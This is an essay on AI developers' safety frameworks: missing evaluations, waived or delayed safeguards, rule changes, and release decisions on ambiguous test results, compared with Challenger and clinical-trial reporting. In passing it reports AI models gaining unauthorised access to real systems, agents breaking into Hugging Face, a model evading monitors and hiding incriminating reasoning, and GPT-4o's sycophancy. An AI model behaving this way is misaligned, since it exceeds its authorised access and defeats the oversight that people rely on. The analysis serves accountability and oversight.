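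Without such a comparison, a list of completed tests says little about omissions. Suppose a system card reports eight evaluations, each for a different danger and each with a reassuring result. If the developer had planned eight, the list is complete. If it had planned ten, two are missing, but the card looks the same in both cases. The difference can be large. In the earlier example of a hacking test, a reader who knew that the developer had run the test and published nothing should have put the chance of a bad result at 72%. If the same figures apply to each of the two missing tests, and the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one result was bad is

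1 − (1 − 0.72)² = 0.92

If the reader knows that the two tests are missing but not whether the developer ran them, the chance that the model has at least one of the two dangerous abilities is 62%. A trustworthy note that the developer ran neither test lowers this to 51%, the reader's estimate before seeing the card. Someone who sees only the eight results can't do any of these calculations. Doctors reading about antidepressants were in the same position until Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's list of trials.

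Readers can compile a list of expected tests from a developer's framework, its registered plan, or its previous system cards. Previous cards are the easiest to find but the least reliable guide. If a developer drops a test from one card, readers who compare the next card only with that one won't notice that the test is missing. A dropped test therefore has to stay on the list, with the reason for dropping it, until the developer replaces it or shows that the danger no longer needs testing.

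Expectations based on past practice also place the greatest burden on developers that test the most. A company that has published 30 evaluations will have to explain each one it drops, while one that has published none will have nothing to explain. A minimum list set by outsiders would reduce this unfairness. The EU Code's four risks are a start, but they specify dangers rather than tests, so a developer could meet an expectation to "evaluate cyber offence" with a week of expert attacks or with 20 multiple-choice questions. Readers could confidently identify a missing test only if the outside list set the dangers every developer must cover and each developer's own plan named the tests.

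## Waiving or delaying a mitigation

A developer that leaves out a mitigation usually has some reason to think its model is dangerous, whereas one that skips an evaluation may not know. This is because under most safety frameworks, a worrying test result triggers the requirement for a mitigation. A missing mitigation is also harder for outsiders to detect than a missing evaluation. Anyone reading a system card can notice that the hacking scores are missing, but a customer whose requests pass through a misuse filter can't tell whether the same filter runs for everyone else.

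### Four ways to leave out a safeguard

In the hypothetical release described earlier, the framework required a misuse filter on all customer access, and one large customer complained that the filter slowed the service. The company could have responded in four ways.

| Response | What the company does | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Turns the filter off for this customer and keeps the rule | The customer, the reason, who approved it, and any earlier waivers |
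| Delay | Turns the filter off until September 1 | The same details, plus the end date and who will turn the filter on |
| Substitute | Turns the filter off and has staff review the customer's conversations each day | The purpose of the filter, and evidence that the review achieves it |
| Rule change | Amends the framework to exempt large customers | The old and new wording, the date, the reason, and any pending case it affects |

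A delay is easy to check, since anyone with access can see whether the filter was running on September 1. But if the company extends the deadline every three months, the delay becomes a permanent waiver, even though each extension looks minor by itself. A substitute is harder to assess, because readers need to know what the original safeguard was for. Daily review can't block a dangerous answer before the customer reads it, although it might reveal a pattern that a filter would miss.

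After a rule change, the company can truthfully report that it followed its framework in full. The customer's traffic is as unprotected as it would be under a waiver, but a list of exceptions would be empty. Only someone who compared the old and new frameworks would notice the change.

Some rules already contain exceptions. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has let the company use different safeguards in different settings. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, the company could rely on access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive testing by simulated attackers that the policy required for general access. Staff who use such an exception are following the rule, so they don't need a waiver. Outsiders would still want to know how many people the exception covers.

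### Six waivers before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle programme left an unusually detailed record of repeated waivers. On January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle Challenger's two booster rockets, causing the shuttle to break apart 73 seconds after launch and killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the joint's history in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

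The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed. But tests showed that a joint could open slightly under pressure, so the backup might not seal. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA normally required a backup for such parts. In March 1983 NASA headquarters waived that requirement for the joint, and the shuttle kept flying.

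In June 1985, engineers discovered that a flight in April had caused worse damage than they had seen before. In a joint at the nozzle, the first ring had never sealed and gas had eroded the second. Marshall then imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for a problem serious enough to justify not launching. The constraint applied to every flight starting with the next one, in July. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row.

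Engineers had a technical argument for continuing to fly. They thought a leak test before the April flight had used too little pressure to reveal a badly seated ring, so they raised the pressure for later flights. But they had not fixed the joint's design, and damage continued to appear.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although work on a better joint was still under way. Staff marked it closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the accident. Mulloy told the commission that the closure was a mistake. As a result, the constraint didn't appear as an open problem in the final reviews, and nobody signed a seventh waiver.

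On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold weather forecast. Marshall officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about this dispute, the constraint or the six waivers. The commission concluded that the waivers had come at the expense of safety, and that NASA had no system forcing every level of management to consider them.

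Each successful flight also made the next waiver easier to defend. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. If the chance of disaster had been one in ten on every flight, six flights in a row would still have succeeded 53% of the time, so six successes could not rule out a risk that nobody would knowingly have accepted.

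The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers and their engineers had gradually come to see damaged rings as normal. She called this the normalization of deviance, and rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. The original design allowed for no damage. When some appeared, engineers analysed it, found what they considered a safe margin, and classified it as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted. Waivers were also routine at NASA, so another one was not a strong warning.

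The two accounts imply different remedies. If the main problem was that Marshall had not passed bad news up, as the commission thought, NASA needed to send waivers to more senior people. If Vaughan was right, those people might have approved them too, because each waiver came with a technical argument that fitted what everyone already believed. NASA would also have needed someone to compare the latest damage with the original standard instead of with the damage from the previous flight.

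On either account, NASA had classified the joint correctly, imposed a formal constraint and documented the waivers, but none of this made anyone decide whether the shuttle should stop flying until the joint was fixed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by renewing its customer's exemption each quarter because nothing had gone wrong in the previous quarter. Entries would be more likely to prompt a decision if each one gave the number of previous waivers, and if renewal after the second or third required approval from someone who had not granted the earlier ones.

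### Explanations in company reports

British company law offers evidence on what happens when organisations may depart from a rule as long as they explain why. Under an approach known as "comply or explain", companies with a main listing in London must say whether they follow a code of good governance and give a reason for any provision they don't follow. One provision, for example, is that the chair and chief executive should be different people.

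*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with the code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations that contained little information. For example, a statement that the board "considers the arrangement appropriate to the company's circumstances" meets the duty to explain but would fit almost any company and departure.

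The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, now asks for a fuller explanation, which should give the background, a clear reason for the departure, its effect and, if it is temporary, the date by which the company expects to comply. In *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021), the council still found explanations that lacked a convincing reason, and companies that claimed full compliance without having followed every provision. It encouraged companies to depart from the code openly when they had good reason, instead of treating full compliance as the goal.

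AI developers would probably have similar incentives. A report with no exceptions looks better than one with five careful explanations, even if the developer that wrote the second is safer. Investors can check some facts themselves, such as whether a company's chair is also its chief executive, but outsiders can't see whether a misuse filter is running, so a false claim of full compliance would be harder to expose. A developer would therefore need to give details that someone could check, such as how much traffic had gone unfiltered and for how long.

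### Substitutes under the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) is stricter than "comply or explain" about security. A signatory sets a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to protect its models against, and adopts a list of measures. It may depart from a listed measure, for example because its computer systems are organised differently, but only if it implements an alternative that achieves the same objective. It must justify the alternative in its Model Report.

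The listed measures include background checks on staff who could gain access to unreleased model weights. Suppose a developer has an office in a country where the law restricts such checks. It could deny everyone there access to the weights and explain that this protects against the same insider threat, but it could not simply say that the checks were impractical. The AI Office could then ask whether those staff lacked access, which is more useful than asking whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

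This makes the Code's treatment of substitutes a good model for other mitigations. Signatories also recognise in the Code's preamble that alternatives to the listed measures deserve consideration for wider adoption if they work as well or better and are more efficient. If several developers justified the same substitute, regulators would have a reason to update the list.

The Code also requires signatories to include a changelog whenever they update their safety frameworks. The changelog must give the date, the version number, and how and why the framework changed. Signatories must give the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it. The public does not automatically receive the changelog or the justification for a substitute security measure.

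### Anthropic's promise to report deviations

Anthropic made a broader public promise in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it still listed as current on December 2, 2026. The company will keep its practices in line with the mitigations described in its latest Risk Report, or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". The next report must cover noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones, and how they affected the overall level of risk.

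Anthropic's promise to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it describes lets readers hold the company to those descriptions. If one report describes a filter on all customer traffic, the next should disclose any important period when the filter was off. But Anthropic may still depart from its description as long as it reports doing so, and it decides which departures are noteworthy. The company says it should make a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but it does not say the same about temporary changes. The policy also does not require it to say who approved a deviation.

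Disclosure can also be slow. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, and each must cover events up to a cut-off date that can be as much as 30 days before publication. A deviation that began the day after one report's cut-off could therefore remain undisclosed for about seven months. Disclosure after that long may still be useful for learning lessons, but it comes too late for outsiders to object while the safeguard is missing.

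Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, shows both the value and the limits of this arrangement. Its introduction lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. The report also discloses the episode described earlier, in which the company's biological weapons filters did not run on contractor traffic for eleven months. The previous report came out in February, while the filters were still off for that traffic.

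The disclosure was detailed enough for readers to judge the danger. Constantin reports that, according to Anthropic, many of the outside vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers, and most of the people with access could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic's later search flagged 440 transcripts from outside its own teams as high risk, all but 62 of them from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers.

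In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had voluntarily revealed, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. He was more troubled by how long such mistakes lasted, and thought Anthropic was right to worry that similar ones remained undiscovered. Because this lapse looks like an oversight, it provides little evidence about whether the company would be as forthcoming about a filter that an executive had chosen to turn off.

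### A rule change eight days before the rule applied

The clearest AI example of a rule change having the same effect as a waiver is one Anthropic made in May 2025. At the time, the company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, included protections against the theft of model weights, and no Anthropic model had yet needed it. On May 14, the company narrowed the list of people ASL-3 had to protect the weights from. On May 22, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

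The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees controlled by a capable foreign government. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic therefore no longer had to show that its security could stop either group.

In its changelog, Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 was designed for did not justify protection against employees who could steal the model's weights. The biological and chemical danger came from large numbers of users getting a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, than through theft. Anthropic thought these employees added little to the risk because there would be few of them. The standard also covered models that could automate AI research,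 but there the main worry was sabotage by the AI itself, which did not depend on stolen weights.

The argument about biology is plausible but incomplete. One employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people an unprotected model, which the company could not take back. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on such a theft being very unlikely, and the changelog contains no estimate of how likely it is.

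Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in May 2025 that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could comply. He also pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders, since this depended on who could access the systems that handled the weights. If a large share of technical staff could, the exclusion was much broader than the term "sophisticated insiders" suggested.

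Discussing later changes to Anthropic's thresholds, Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, when staff are rushing towards a release and likely to rationalise. He thinks developers should sometimes keep to a rule even after they have come to consider it foolish.

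The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rule in order to release the model. A company about to apply a standard for the first time will look at it more closely and may find real mistakes. Anthropic could have added one sentence to the changelog stating whether its security on May 13 met the old wording. If it didn't, the amendment had the same effect as a waiver for Claude Opus 4, though it wasn't called one; otherwise, the amendment made no difference to the release. The EU Code, published two months later, requires a signatory's security goal to cover insider threats.

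In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy, although readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. GovAI adds that, under a footnote in the older policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Strict requirements also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI preferred an openly explained change to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep in practice.

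### Frameworks that became less specific

Anthropic at least published its reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, and several commitments became weaker or vaguer without a clear justification.

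| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Have outside teams test its safeguards | "May" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Update its safety argument through further testing and revised threat models | "May" update it if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
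| Google DeepMind | Set the AI research threshold at a substantial acceleration, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | Refers to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |

Unlike the earlier one, Google DeepMind's new framework also let the company justify a release partly by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. A developer could then relax its safeguards because others had relaxed theirs.

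These edits remove the need for future waivers. A company that says it "will" have outsiders test its safeguards breaks a commitment if it doesn't, and should explain why. If it says only that it "may" do so, it can skip the tests for every model without ever making an exception. Trial registries had a similar problem, because researchers who registered vague outcomes could not be caught switching them. California's SB 53 could make such edits more tempting, since it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

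Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that either company might have strengthened its internal practice while simplifying its public document, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. But they object that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders can't distinguish learning from backsliding. They contrast this with Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which weakened a more important commitment, the promise to pause, but came with extensive public reasoning. A good explanation therefore gives critics specific reasoning to dispute, but it doesn't show that a framework remained strong.

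### Safeguards inside the company

Many public commitments cover models that customers can use, but staff may run the same models, or more capable ones, with fewer protections. Gioino (2026) reported in October, in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that two GovAI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, had raised this concern at a briefing in Washington. Chan said that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents, but did not name a specific case.

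OpenAI has acknowledged that it intentionally did not enable safeguards during a test in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes", gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

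Turning off these safeguards can be reasonable, because a refusal would hide how well the model can hack. But the developer then relies on a substitute, usually a test environment cut off from the internet. In Anthropic's three cases, an outside company's environment was misconfigured and the models could reach the internet, which made turning off the safeguards dangerous.

A record of the decision to turn safeguards off for testing needed to name the isolation that made this acceptable and the person who had checked that isolation before the test began. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found the incidents only through a large retrospective review, which it started after the events at OpenAI.

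Whether running a model without a safeguard counts as a waiver depends on the developer's rules. If a framework requires filters only for customers, staff can run a model without them and have nothing to report. Anthropic has begun building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of best practices. If staff must override a control to turn off a safeguard, the company can require them to give a reason and an end date when they do so.

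## Releasing a model on an ambiguous result

An ambiguous test result neither shows that a model has crossed a threshold nor rules it out, so the developer doesn't know whether its rules call for a safeguard. A developer that waives a safeguard, by contrast, normally knows that its rules called for one. If the developer releases the model after an ambiguous result without more tests or extra protection, it has treated the result as a pass.

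More exactly, suppose that a framework sets a threshold at T, and that the true value could reasonably lie anywhere between L and U. The model has crossed the threshold if L is at least T, and is below it if U is less than T. The result is ambiguous if

L < T ≤ U

The invented biology trial fits this definition, with a threshold of 2 and a range from 0.9 to 2.8.

### Four sources of ambiguity

| Source | Example | What would reduce it |
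|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts | The model fails a task 30 times | More attempts |
| Weak elicitation | The model fails because it lacked a tool that an attacker would give it | Better prompts, tools and training for the people using it |
| A test that does not match the threat | The model answers written questions, but the danger lies in laboratory work | A more realistic test |
| Experts who disagree | Three of six specialists think the model's instructions would work | Agreement beforehand on what evidence would settle the matter |

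Running the same test again helps only with the first source. Published ranges also tend to cover only that source, because statistical formulas account for the number of people or attempts but not for bad prompts or an unrealistic task. The true range between L and U is therefore often wider than the reported one.

### No successes in 30 attempts

Suppose a model makes 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so by the usual 95% standard the test can't exclude a success rate of nearly 10%. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit is approximately

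3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A 10% success rate could be dangerous, since someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. That many attempts are feasible in an automated test, but not in one where each attempt takes a person eight weeks in a laboratory.

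The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts at each of three similar tasks provide less evidence than 30 attempts at different tasks. The limit applies only to the model as the developer tested it. If the prompts were poor, the model might succeed with better ones even after 3,000 failures.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology produced an ambiguous result of this kind. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety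 filters turned off. They had preregistered the trial, and the primary outcome was completing all three core tasks.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) managed this, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chance of success by three quarters and also with AI multiplying it by 2.6. A newspaper could fairly report that AI had made no significant difference, but many readers would conclude that it had made no difference at all, which the result does not show.

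The range is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI made no difference, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubled success rate.

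Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that combined the tasks. They used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 86%.

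The trial also had two of the other sources of ambiguity, limited user skill and limited realism. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so more skilled users might have gained more. However, the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. The researchers also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks. They warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable, partly because models have since improved.

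Even careful researchers find such results hard to summarise. The abstract's conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures" is stronger than the range for the primary outcome supports. But the same sentence also reports that AI was associated with a modest benefit, and the discussion notes that the low success rates limit what the trial can show.

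### Favourable wording in medicine

Medical researchers often describe unclear results favourably. *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 trials published in December 2006 whose primary outcome was not significant. It found "spin", meaning wording that presents the treatment as beneficial anyway or distracts readers from the main result, in 18% of the titles and 58% of the conclusions in the abstracts.

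Some articles emphasised a secondary outcome that had turned out well. Others treated the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments worked equally well. AI developers are more likely to make the second mistake, because a developer testing for danger usually hopes to find nothing, while a drug company usually wants to find an effect. Small, noisy tests often miss real effects, which works against the drug company but helps the developer. If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, a weaker test gives the developer a better chance of passing.

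### Deciding in advance what an unclear result will count as

In medicine, researchers use non-inferiority trials to try to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the existing one. The new treatment may be cheaper or easier to take. Before the trial, they set a margin, which is the largest loss of benefit they would accept. They can claim success only if the whole range of plausible losses is smaller than that margin.

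Suppose an existing antibiotic cures 80% of patients, and doctors would accept up to ten percentage points fewer cures from a pill that patients take once a day instead of four times. A large trial finds two points fewer cures, with a plausible range from seven fewer to three more. The new pill passes because even the worst plausible loss is less than ten points. A small trial also finds two points fewer, but with a range from 14 fewer to ten more, so the pill fails. Because an unclear result counts against the researchers, they have a reason to run a trial large enough to give a clear one.

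As with any pass mark, a framework has to set its threshold before the results come in. The choice can change the conclusion. The range from 0.74 to 2.62 in Hong and colleagues' combined analysis is ambiguous if the threshold is a doubling of novices' success, but it rules out a tripling when only statistical noise is considered.

A developer could adopt the same approach by adding one sentence to its test plan, saying that it will treat a model as having crossed the threshold if the range includes the threshold. In the invented release, this rule would have triggered the stronger safeguards after the biology trial on June 1, and the chief executive would have had to either apply them or record an exception.

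If patients in a non-inferiority trial forget to take their pills, the two groups become more alike and the new treatment looks better than it should. Researchers therefore often analyse the results twice, once for everyone who enrolled and once for only those who followed the instructions. Hong and colleagues did both analyses and found that the gap in growing cells widened from 13.5 to 17.2 percentage points among people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Weak elicitation has the same effect as forgotten pills, because a model that people use badly looks harmless, so a margin is useful only if the plan also sets a minimum standard of elicitation.

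### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards for biological and other weapons, so it applied them. It described this as a precaution, although the policy as worded already required it.

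The default was practical because the safeguards were ready. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on them when its most recent model did not need them, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. If it had waited for an unclear result before starting, it would have had to either delay the release for a long time or waive the requirement. The default did not stop Anthropic from weakening the safeguards themselves, and eight days earlier the company had narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from certain insiders.

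By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached certain thresholds. One of these, AI R&D-4, concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had set scores on automated tests below which it could easily conclude that a model had not reached this threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached those scores. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model, with current or near-future tools, could replace such a researcher.

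Some of the 16 did think the model might already be able to with sufficiently powerful software around it. Experimental software had more than doubled the model's score on one test, which was some evidence for this. The survey was also small. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's staff, up to 17% of staff could have disagreed with them, by the same calculation as for the 30 failed attempts. The 16 also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

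Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that reaching this conclusion required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard that AI R&D-4 would require, for every frontier model more capable than that one. It did so for Opus 4.6, and judged the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low but not negligible". The other requirement for a model over the threshold, ASL-3 security, was already in place. Much of what would have followed from crossing the threshold therefore happened anyway, so less depended on the survey.

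Outsiders could also check the argument. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the sabotage report and published a review in March. In a broader Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's separate *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The claim could still be true, but METR's conclusion suggests that an argument from many kinds of evidence can leave as much doubt as a single test.

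Anthropic handled its next biological weapons threshold differently. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though it admitted this was less clear than it would like. The model did better than its predecessors on a range of biology tests, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful than the previous model and made errors serious enough that the resulting protocols would not have worked. Anthropic had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which abilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information, and repeating the tests would not have improved that understanding.

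In this case Anthropic did not write an equivalent of the sabotage report, and it released the model with the existing ASL-3 safeguards. The rule that had applied to Opus 4 required a finding that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, which is more demanding than finding that it had not crossed the threshold. A strict reading of that rule would have required stronger safeguards, or at least an explanation of why the remaining doubt was small enough to ignore.

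### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users relied on. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release it.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The company considered whether the testers' doubts alone were enough reason to hold back the update, decided to launch it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

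The right decision was harder to see before the release than afterwards. None of the testers had explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release, and describes how hard it is to work out what is wrong with a model that only seems odd. If testers have vague doubts about most new models, a company that stopped a release whenever they had such doubts would release very few models.

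OpenAI could have set a milder default than stopping the release. For instance, it might have decided in advance that if any expert tester reported unexplained odd behaviour, the team would spend a week investigating and limit the update to a small group in the meantime. The team might still have missed the problem, particularly if it had looked only at tone. But it would have had to search for a cause before letting favourable user ratings outweigh the testers' doubts. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of such doubts, even when the measurements look good, but it has not said how strong the doubts must be.

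### Astra

OpenAI faced a much more dangerous uncertainty in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking under its safety framework. It came to that conclusion on the night of August 6 and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

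Before it had a clearer answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that many of the paused activities were still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It had also paused some training for two weeks, partly in response to the separate incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

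Meanwhile, OpenAI ran tests to settle the question. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but the company worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected web browser and take full control of an operating system. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios]' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no model had done so before.

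OpenAI's assessment took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets". If OpenAI had treated the August result as a pass, it would have used the model internally during that time with weaker controls than the model turned out to need. A written default would have changed little about the company's immediate response, but it would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI had paused everything it had planned to pause, instead of accepting its decisions about each activity.

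OpenAI released Astra on September 3, with its most advanced hacking abilities available only to a limited group. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), staff found it harder to detect misbehaviour by reading Astra's reasoning than by reading its predecessor's. Astra's reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information, and when staff instructed the model to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI noted that its evidence came largely from tests with such instructions. Its other tests suggested that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than the previous model.

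In one set of those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. *Path to Astra* does not give the number of test runs, so readers can't tell how reassuring Astra's result is. If there were 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if there were 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3%. The company disclosed the loss of visibility prominently, but it had not announced beforehand how much loss would be too much. With an announced limit, it would have had to stay within the limit, delay the release, or record an exception.

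### Recording the reasons for going ahead

The EU Code requires signatories to explain why they released a model despite such doubts. Under Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, headed "Reasons for proceeding", a Model Report must give a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including the safety margin. It must also list reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it.

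The safety margin has to allow for the limits of the evidence. The Code's examples include weak elicitation, improvements in the model after testing, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A signatory that had underestimated its last two models would have reason to use a wider margin for the third. The Code does not set the size of the margin, and signatories write their own criteria for what is acceptable, so two companies with the same ambiguous result could reach different decisions and both comply.

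The list of conditions is the most useful of the three for checking a decision later. In the invented release, the developer might write that its biology argument would fail if better prompting raised the model's score by a fifth, or if an outside trial found that the model doubled novices' progress. If either happened, the developer would have to update its Model Report. It could not easily argue that the new evidence was unimportant, because it had already told the AI Office that such evidence would defeat its argument.

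Anthropic's current policy adds a review after the decision, though for a narrower set of decisions. If the company starts using a significantly riskier model internally between two Risk Reports, and no report would otherwise examine that decision, Anthropic must discuss in the next report how it made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given any important new information.

Looking back in this way could show a company whether it tends to be too confident. But people easily mistake a risky decision that turned out well for a safe one, as happened with the shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. The review would be more informative if the company had written down an estimate with each decision, because it could then compare many estimates with what happened.

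### Who should bear the burden of proof

Setting a default means deciding who loses when the evidence is unclear. The main argument for placing the burden on developers is that they control the evidence. They choose how many attempts to run and how much effort to put into elicitation, so if doubt counts in favour of release, they gain by testing less. Developers have also erred on the side of too little caution. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The EU Code takes a similar position by recognising the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data.

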